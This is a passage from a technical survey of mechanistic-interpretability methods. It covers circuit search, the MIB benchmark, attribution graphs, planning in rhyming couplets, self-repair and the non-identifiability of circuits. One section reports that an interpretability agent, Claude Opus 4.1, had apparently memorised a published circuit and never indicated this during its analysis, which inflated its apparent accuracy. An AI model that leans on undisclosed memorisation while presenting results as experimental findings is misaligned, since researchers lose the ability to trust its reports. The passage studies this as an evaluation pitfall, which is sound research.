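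An edge with a mask value between 0 and 1 has no clear meaning in a circuit diagram, and rounding many such values at the end could change the result. DiscoGP therefore rounds each mask to 0 or 1 whenever it runs the model, but uses the unrounded value to calculate the gradient. It also adds random noise during training so that the search tries different combinations. Chen and colleagues extended this method, and one circuit they found has 1,158 edges, or 3.6% of those in GPT-2 small. It always gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one.

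High accuracy is weaker evidence for a learned mask than for a circuit found by testing edges, because the optimiser can select any subgraph that does the task, even one the intact model doesn't rely on. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by searching networks whose trained weights they had reset, which should contain no real circuit. An earlier mask method still improved its objective, especially with zero ablation. This is a reason to be careful with DiscoGP, which also uses zero ablation.

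Most search methods also need a corrupted version of each prompt. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues argue in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that these prompt pairs are hard to construct, which has largely confined circuit research to a few standard tasks. Their toolkit includes IBCircuit, a mask method that needs only clean prompts but by default trains for 1,000 passes through the data.

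### The MIB benchmark

Researchers tested their methods on different tasks and with different measures, so it was hard to tell which method worked best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track has four tasks: Mary and John sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the set of corrupted prompts is fixed.

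Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two summary scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\, dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is better when it is higher. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is best at 0. Some of the original CMD scores were:

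| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

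EAP-IG had the best average on both scores. Real patching did much worse in Qwen 2.5, even though EAP-IG only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran real patching on fewer examples because it is so slow, and an edge's effect on its own may not predict what happens when many edges change at once. The second reason cannot be the whole explanation, because the learned mask considers edges together and didn't come first either. The learned mask also needs too much memory for the larger models.

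Edin and colleagues have since reported the best results on the circuit track with GIM, a version of EAP that adjusts the gradients for parts that compensate for one another.

The scores mostly measure large circuits. Both integrals give equal weight to equal ranges of $k$, so with the benchmark's ten sizes, circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer, which are the ones researchers usually want, contribute only about 7% of the total weight. The full model always has a faithfulness of 1, so a method whose smaller circuits all have a faithfulness of 0 still gets a CPR of 0.25, about the same as choosing edges at random.

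CPR has a more serious flaw. It rewards circuits for outperforming the model, even though such circuits describe a different computation from the model's own. A method that matched the model perfectly at every circuit size would score 1, but a method can score higher by leaving out the parts that lower the right answer's logit. On multiple choice in Qwen 2.5, the learned mask had a CPR of 1.17, but it did worse than EAP on CMD, which counts outperforming the model as an error.

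Mueller and colleagues intended CPR for finding parts that help with a task, and it is reasonable for that purpose. They suggest CMD for explaining the full algorithm. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, makes the same suggestion.

### Reusing a search across tasks

All these methods start from scratch on each new behaviour. Khadka tried to use reinforcement learning to train a search procedure once and reuse it. A small network takes a graph of GPT-2 small as input. At each step it removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all of a component's outgoing edges, or stops. It is rewarded for removing edges and penalised if faithfulness falls below a target.

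Khadka trained the network on twelve behaviours (four variants each of the name, greater-than and Python tasks) and then tested it on seven new ones. Without further training, its circuits for six of these contained most or all of the components that earlier studies had identified. For subject-verb agreement, the circuit contained 11 of the 12. Brief extra training on each new behaviour made all of the circuits smaller and most of them more faithful. The table shows how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.9, which Khadka measured using KL divergence.

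| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Subject-verb agreement (new) | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Simple syllogism (new) | 108 | over 3,000 | 290 |

The learned search usually beat EAP-IG when many edges contributed to the behaviour, but ACDC almost always found smaller circuits. Each learned search takes about 2,500 runs, fewer than ACDC, but the initial training took about 600,000 runs and the extra training adds about 40,000 for each new behaviour. Without the extra training, the method would have to cover roughly 100 behaviours before it used fewer runs in total than ACDC, and its circuits would be larger and often less faithful.

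The method also depends on EAP-IG, which first reduces the 32,000 edges to 3,000 candidates. Khadka had to leave out induction because a faithful circuit for it needed about 16,000 candidate edges. The result shows that some skill in pruning transfers between tasks in one small model, but the method isn't yet a practical replacement for the other methods.

### Language-model agents that explain the parts

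A search method produces a list of edges, but someone still has to work out what each component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave this job to Claude Opus 4.1, a language model Anthropic released in 2025. For each component in a known circuit, Claude could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations on prompts it wrote. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. It made about 14 tool calls per component, then grouped components with similar roles.

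Haklay and colleagues tested the system on six published circuits. A second language model, GPT-5, judged whether each explanation matched the human researchers' explanation. The agent's explanations often matched, but the agent did no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered once.

Some of the disagreements may come from human error. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time.

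Agreement with the published answer can also be misleading, because Claude may have memorised it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the circuit's heads by layer and number and described their roles. It named all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads correctly, but included two heads in the duplicate-token class that Wang and colleagues had not. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. During the actual analysis, Claude did not indicate that it recognised the task, so a researcher reading only its explanations could easily have missed the problem.

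To find out how much the system relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone cannot explain the performance. At lower levels of noise, accuracy barely changed. Claude may have detected the pattern despite the noise, or it may have used memory to compensate for the missing information.

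An agent may be able to guess well even without memorised results. Claude also proposed a plausible algorithm for a task about which object is in which box, although it did not report knowing the published circuit. Testing agents on circuits with no published explanation would be fairer, but the judge would then have no human answer to compare against.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't need a human answer for comparison. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They swap the QK matrices of two heads, then separately the OV matrices, and use the average change in output as the distance between the heads. A silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is higher when heads are close to others in their group and far from the rest. For the Mary and John circuit, the human grouping scored 0.21, the agent's averaged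 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. The test can expose a poor grouping, but it does not check whether the agent's description of a group is correct.

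## Circuits of learned features and multi-step prediction

Explaining a circuit head by head works best when each head performs one sub-task. On longer tasks, several sub-tasks may depend on the same heads, in which case identifying the heads explains little. Some researchers therefore build circuits from smaller units called features, which a second network learns from the model's activations.

### Heads in step-by-step reasoning

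In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to match heads to sub-tasks in Llama-2 7B, which has 1,024 heads. They used puzzles about invented creatures so that the model could not rely on facts from its training. For example, given "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus", the model has to work out whether Max is bright and write down each step.

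They divided the written reasoning into ten steps of three kinds: deciding which statement to use next, copying it, and inferring something new, such as that Max is a tumpus. For each kind of step, they scored every head by patching, kept the high-scoring heads, and mean-ablated the others.

The heads for inference did well on all ten steps, including copying, which is evidence against each kind of step having its own circuit. It also took fewer of these heads than heads for deciding or copying to get good results. The three sets shared many heads. With only about 400 heads left, the model kept over 90% of its original accuracy.

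Dutta and colleagues suggest that inference already involves the other two tasks, because the model has to find a matching statement and copy a word from it. Their scores may also have made the differences harder to see. Removing a head did more harm the further its score was from the average in either direction, so a head with a low score could still be important.

The heads differed more clearly by depth. The heads that wrote the answer were all in the second half of the model, while earlier layers mixed information between the names of related creatures. Several heads wrote the same answer at once, using the question, the steps already written, or even the solved examples in the prompt, although the same invented word could have a different role there.

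### Three kinds of learned dictionary

Features are meant to separate concepts that a head or a neuron may mix. Researchers get them by training a separate network to reproduce some of the model's activations while keeping most of that network's units at zero.

| Network | What it takes in | What it must reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place in the model | The same activations |
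| Transcoder | The input to one feed-forward layer | That layer's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | The outputs of all the feed-forward layers |

A sparse autoencoder and a transcoder can have the same form:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z$ lists the feature activations and $\hat{y}$ is the reconstruction. Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalises active features. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs $x$ itself, so its features describe what the model represents at one point. Connecting them to features after the next feed-forward layer still requires tracing through that layer's neurons. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the layer. Each transcoder feature reads one direction from the layer's input and writes another to the layer's output.

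In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the reconstruction for layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. If several layers in a row strengthen the same concept, ordinary transcoders need a feature for it in each layer, but a cross-layer transcoder may need only one. This makes circuits smaller, at the cost of many more weights to train.

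Researchers label features by looking at the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote. These labels are often rough, and some features respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues note that the rest of their method would also work with ordinary neurons.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a circuit of features for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate next tokens and the errors left by the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

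1. **Replace the feed-forward layers.** They substitute the cross-layer transcoder's output for that of every feed-forward layer and leave the attention layers in place. In an 18-layer test model, this replacement model had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of prompts. They had excluded easy prompts, where the original was at least 80% confident.
2. **Correct it for one prompt.** They add the difference between each real output and its reconstruction as an "error node". They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the corrected version a local replacement model, as opposed to the full one in step 1.
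3. **Draw the edges.** With attention and normalisation frozen, features affect one another linearly. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ times a fixed weight, $a_s w_{s \to t}$, and the input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges.
4. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand.
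5. **Intervene.** They suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 into a "say Austin" feature, and a "capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 into the same feature. Each edge is the activation times the weight, so the edges are 2.0 and 1.2. If an error node adds 0.3, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.5. About 9% of that input is unexplained, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

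The corrected model always reproduces the original output exactly on its prompt because the error nodes make up any difference, so this match is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Only the interventions test that, and some are weak tests because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which makes effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, consider changes in the model's actual output the most important evidence.

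They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that it does this both in two steps, by retrieving Texas and then its capital, and through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the two-step path, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

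| Change to the features | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most convincing because the two-step account predicted a specific answer, "Sacramento", when "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland were substituted. Suppressing a feature can change an answer just by disrupting the model, but disruption would be unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted state. Substituting places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention. The experiment shows that an intermediate result can determine the answer, but it doesn't measure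 how often the model uses one for other questions.

The shortcut is less certain because the transcoder itself may create one. In a toy model whose true computation was known, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* found that a cross-layer transcoder could represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations without changing the output. The usual penalty on active features could encourage this. It hides the intermediate steps, so it could make two-step recall look more like memorisation.

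Arithmetic gives another example of an intermediate result. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for adding 4 and 5 promote the answer "9" by default. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the same addition features also help produce "27". The model can therefore use the same partial result as an answer or as an input to the next step.

Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report that the two-step circuit in Gemma 2 2B looks similar to Claude's. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations say in a joint report that the replications have reproduced many of the original findings, but that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing the important parts.

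The joint report also describes a more basic limit, which is that each graph covers only one run of the model. It can show how the model gets from Dallas to Austin but not how it stores capitals in general. For addition, graphs show "lookup table" features that respond, for example, when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The graphs don't show the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, possibly because training a transcoder preserves information about each number but not the geometric relationships between numbers.

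A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, reads intermediate concepts without building a graph. A Jacobian is a matrix of the rates at which later numbers change when earlier ones change slightly. Averaging Jacobians over many token positions gives one linear map per layer for reading what the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, recovered intermediate steps more reliably by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding groups that gave poor readings.

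### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In the Dallas case, the model forms its intermediate result just before the answer. In a rhyming couplet, it is useful to represent a word long before writing it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The attribution graph for "rabbit" showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. This suggests that the model found possible rhymes in advance rather than improvising one at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for the word "like", where they promoted features for making a comparison.

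When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model more often ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In one case it dropped "like" and wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green", at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

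In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with the added word 70% of the time. After a line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes. The 70% measures how often the intervention imposes an ending, not how often the model chooses one in advance on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

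### When a represented word counts as a plan

A head that detects a repeated name records information about text already in the prompt, which later heads use to predict the next word. The "rabbit" features represent a word that has not appeared yet, and they influence the words before it so that it fits. These features are closer to a goal in the limited sense that they represent an outcome and shape the steps towards it, but this does not imply that the model wants to write "rabbit".

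Hanna and Ameisen turn this distinction into two conditions. In forward planning, a representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept. Suppose a model already represents "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas", and this later causes it to write "Austin". This is forward planning. It would also be backward planning if the representation caused the model to write "is", but the model probably would have written "is" anyway.

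Three results would count against the planning interpretation:

- Changing the representation affects the rhyme only just before the final word.
- Researchers can read the coming rhyme from the line break, but replacing the activations there does not change it.
- The words in between do not make the represented ending more likely.

All three have turned up in open models.

### Rhymes in open models

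In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to Gemma 2 2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that promoted a later word. Suppressing such a feature early also had to change the next word, change at least one other word before the later one, and remove the later word. No feature met all of these conditions. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model appeared to improvise.

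The same test gave mixed results on programming problems. In one, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Features promoting "1" were already active when the model was about to write an earlier comma. Suppressing them made the model close the bracket instead, and the "1" never appeared. However, anything that closed the bracket early would also have removed the "1", so in this test an effect on the comma can look like a plan to write "1".

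In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations at a single token. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without the change, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with a change towards the "light" rhyme.

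Changing the last word of the first line in this way redirected the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in a few that rhymed poorly. By itself this is weak evidence of planning, because the second line has to rhyme with that word, and a model could manage this by attending to the word only at the end of the second line.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words of the second line help prepare for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then let the model supply a new ending. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have helped. They conclude that implicit planning is present even in models with 1 billion parameters.

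Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they suppressed features for the rhyme's sound and strengthened features for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest model produced ordinary rhymes about 60% of the time. But the lines written under this intervention did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did. With the intervention still active, the model was about equally likely to end either line with the new rhyme.

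The two tests measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the new ending had to depend on the second line's own words. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the intervention in place, and these could produce the new rhyme regardless of the words in between.

The Qwen3 circuits also suggest how a model can rhyme without much preparation. Near the end of the second line, features for an approaching line ending cause heads to attend back to the first line. These heads carry over information about the rhyme's sound, which makes rhyming words more likely.

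The evidence for planning in Qwen3 is stronger over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Suppressing features for the coming noun made "an" less likely. Making them five times as strong often corrected mistakes in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The same changes had almost no effect when the right article was "a", the more common one, so the model may depend on the plan only when it has to override its usual choice.

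### Information at the line break

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compares the information researchers can read from a model's activations at the line break with the information the model uses. Ma and Rui trained a simple classifier to predict the coming rhyme word from these activations. In the largest model of each of three families, the classifier did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the next line. They then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line took the other rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

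| Model | Patch at the last word of line 1 | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break, which replaced the rhyme word as the main influence on the rhyme around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five heads in layers 28 and 30. When they replaced only what these heads carried over from the rhyme word with what the heads would have carried over from a different one, the rhyme changed to match 57% of the time. Replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer changed it 63% of the time, and random sets of heads had no effect. These figures are imprecise because they come from five pairs of prompts, and the experiment did not test whether the model chose the words in between to lead up to the rhyme.

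Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In Gemma 2 9B, two heads read from the last word of the first line and from the line break. Patching these heads recovered 59% to 93% of the effect on the next word in four examples. The heads attended to the same places throughout the second line but usually affected the prediction only near the end of that line. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not use the line break in this way, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

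Jacopin (2026) repeated the Claude intervention on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters in *Planning or Improvisation?*. The prompts ended just before the rhyme word. Adding features for a new word worked at only one position, which was almost always the final one and never a line break. Adding random features had a much smaller effect, but it was also greatest at the end, so the location partly reflects how close an intervention is to the output.

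These prompts left nothing for the models to plan, so Jacopin also had them generate the whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the features at the line break made the new word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but left the rhyme unchanged. One line began with the new word "Around" and still ended with "out", which fitted the original rhyme.

The features might have been the wrong ones, because Jacopin chose them by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing a completed rhyme. To address this, Jacopin ran a test that did not use features, replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin interprets the results as a limit on where the Claude finding applies,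 not as a refutation. In Claude, the intervention worked a whole line before the rhyme, so closeness to the output cannot explain its effect.

### Why a head attends where it does

Attribution graphs can show that a head carried a rhyme's sound from one line to the next, but not why it attended to the first line, because the method freezes attention weights. Lindsey and colleagues saw this problem when they asked Claude for the opposite of "small". Features for antonyms helped activate features for "large" mainly by changing where heads attended, which the graph could not show.

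Features can also help to explain attention. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of feature directions, a head's attention score splits into one term for each pair of features, one at the query position $i$ and one at the key position $j$:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_f \sum_g a_f\, b_g\; d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g$$

Here $a_f$ and $b_g$ are the activations of features at the two positions, and $d_f$ and $d_g$ are their directions. For example, in a multiple-choice question, an "about to answer" feature at the end of the prompt might have an activation of 2, and a "correct option" feature at option B an activation of 3. If the product of their directions with $W_{QK}$ is 0.5, this pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the attention score for B. A real calculation also has terms for whatever the features don't reconstruct.

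In July 2025, Anthropic published a method that explains attention through such interactions and adds them to attribution graphs (*Transformer Circuits Thread*). In November, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (*Circuits Updates*, 2025) examined query and key features on 129 multiple-choice questions to study how harmful content affects the choice of answer. They describe the work as preliminary.

A more ambitious approach replaces attention layers as well as feed-forward layers. In April 2025, Anthropic described multitoken transcoders, which take in the residual stream at every position in the text and predict the output of an attention layer or a whole transformer layer. An ordinary transcoder can treat each position separately, but a multitoken transcoder also has to learn which positions exchange information. The researchers had many possible designs and no clear measure for comparing them,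 so they were studying separate parts of the problem with simpler experiments.

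## Whether a found circuit is the model's mechanism

A faithful circuit reproduces a model's answers when researchers ablate everything else. This shows what the circuit can do under that ablation. Calling it the model's mechanism is a stronger claim about what the intact model does on an ordinary prompt.

### Strict tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the stronger claim into three statistical tests:

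- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should be as likely to score above the full model as below it.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining parts should be unrelated to the full model's scores. If the two still rise and fall together, some of the relevant computation lies outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing a useless edge would. To get useless edges for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

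| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled from programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python function descriptions | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Only circuits in transformers with compiler-written weights passed every test. The other circuits still differed greatly from random subgraphs, but Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges from two of them with little effect.

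Equivalence is an odd standard because it depends on how often the circuit outscores the model, but not by how much. A circuit therefore fails if its logit difference is always 0.01 too low, but passes if it is 5 too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest. The failures on independence are more informative because they mean that the circuit leaves out parts of the model that bear on the task. There is a well-documented reason to expect such omissions.

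### Parts that take over

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This effect is also called self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 small developed backup heads because of dropout, but McGrath and colleagues saw compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

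In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on the full range of training text and found self-repair in several model families and sizes. It was incomplete on average and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the head's original effect. Some of it involves no dedicated backup. Removing a head changes the divisor in the final normalisation, which can increase the effect of all the other contributions. Small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output also play a part, because they cancel less when the head is missing.

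Self-repair makes scoring parts one at a time unreliable. In GPT-2 small, removing all three name movers lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, according to *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing them together with the eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest.

Philosophers of causation have a standard example of this problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so removing her throw does not change the outcome, even though her throw broke the bottle. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and then ask what happens without Suzy's throw.

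Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply this idea to language models. They patch a set of parts $M$ with corrupted values and pin some later parts $W$ to the values they had on the clean prompt, so that those parts cannot respond:

$$\text{effect}(M) = m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{clean},\ M \text{ corrupted},\ W \text{ pinned})$$

Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, while head B adds nothing when A is intact and 2.5 when A is corrupted. Corrupting A then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5, because B adds 2.5. If B's output is held at zero, corrupting A lowers the difference by the full 3.

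Researchers seldom know in advance which parts will compensate, so the method averages over many choices of what to pin. For the Mary and John circuit, this reversed the ranking of the two groups:

| Group of heads | Effect, later parts free | Effect, later parts pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The backup heads matter even without ablation, partly because several of them are already weak name movers. But a search that relied on the first column would rank them above the heads that do most of the copying.

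### Searching for sets of parts

Testing every set of heads is infeasible, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a search method called JuntaLearner. It gives each head a score and repeatedly draws sets of heads, favouring high-scoring heads. It patches all the heads in a set at once, with or without pinning later heads, and raises their scores if the patch has a large effect. The sets start large, so that a name mover and its backup are often patched together, and then shrink to separate the important heads from the rest.

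JuntaLearner improves modestly on simpler methods. Across fifteen combinations of models and tasks, with one configuration per model, its average necessity score was 0.65, compared with 0.64 for patching each head separately. (These averages give extra weight to small circuits.) On Llama 3.1 8B, its main advantage is speed. It took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, while separate patching took 97 minutes.

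Pinning explains the name circuit well, but it did not generally produce better circuits. Pinning every eligible later head lowered all the average scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. Searching over sets of heads was more useful. In all three models, starting with large sets and shrinking them worked better than training on single heads.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from a known circuit and looks for its backups. It measures each remaining head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the known heads, then ranks heads by how much the effect grew. Given the three name movers, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight backups, where 0.5 is chance. The best of four rankings based on the intact model scored 0.665.

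The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, so the growth doesn't simply reflect damage to the model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage and sat at similar depths, the score fell to 0.40. The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every possible measurement of single heads in the intact model.

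### Noising and denoising measure different effects

Compensation is one case of a more general problem, which is that a part's effect depends on what the other parts are doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term. For an attention head with a clean logit difference of 4.0, a corrupted one of −3.0, a denoised one of −0.2 and a noised one of 2.6, the interaction is

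$$\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{denoised}} - \text{LD}_{\text{noised}} + \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}} = 4.0 + 0.2 - 2.6 - 3.0 = -1.4$$

Denoising this head gains 2.8 and noising it loses 1.4. The interaction is the loss minus the gain, or −1.4, and its negative sign suggests that other parts of the model compensate for the head. A positive sign means that the rest of the model amplifies the head's effect. In GPT-2 small, the interaction is negative for a name mover, L9H9, and positive for an S-inhibition head, L8H6.

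The interaction tends to be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads in almost the same order (correlation 0.92). With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. Denoising alone misses the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, which score near zero because they are useful only when the heads that read their output are also working properly.

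Patching more heads can have a smaller effect. In GPT-2 small, patching all 144 heads with values from prompts with unrelated names lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the drop from patching only the 26 heads in the name circuit.

Benchmarks built from compiled programs mostly lack these effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled programs and found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of them. A search method that does well on such programs may therefore do worse on a trained model. Compiled circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests, but for the same reason, this is little evidence of how strict those tests are for circuits in trained models.

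A large patching effect is still good evidence that a part matters on the prompts tested, but a small effect is weak evidence that it does not. To claim that a circuit is complete, researchers have to remove the parts they found and search again.

### Two circuits with almost no edges in common

More than one circuit may explain the same behaviour, although researchers write about "the" induction circuit as if there could be only one. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, they trained feed-forward networks on logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every explanation that met the usual criteria. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal states. The number of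 valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence cannot single out one answer.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used a learned mask to find one circuit for the Mary and John task, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges.

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
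|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for other tasks, with overlaps of 4% to 11%. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms for a task are active in the model at once, and that a search finds only one of them.

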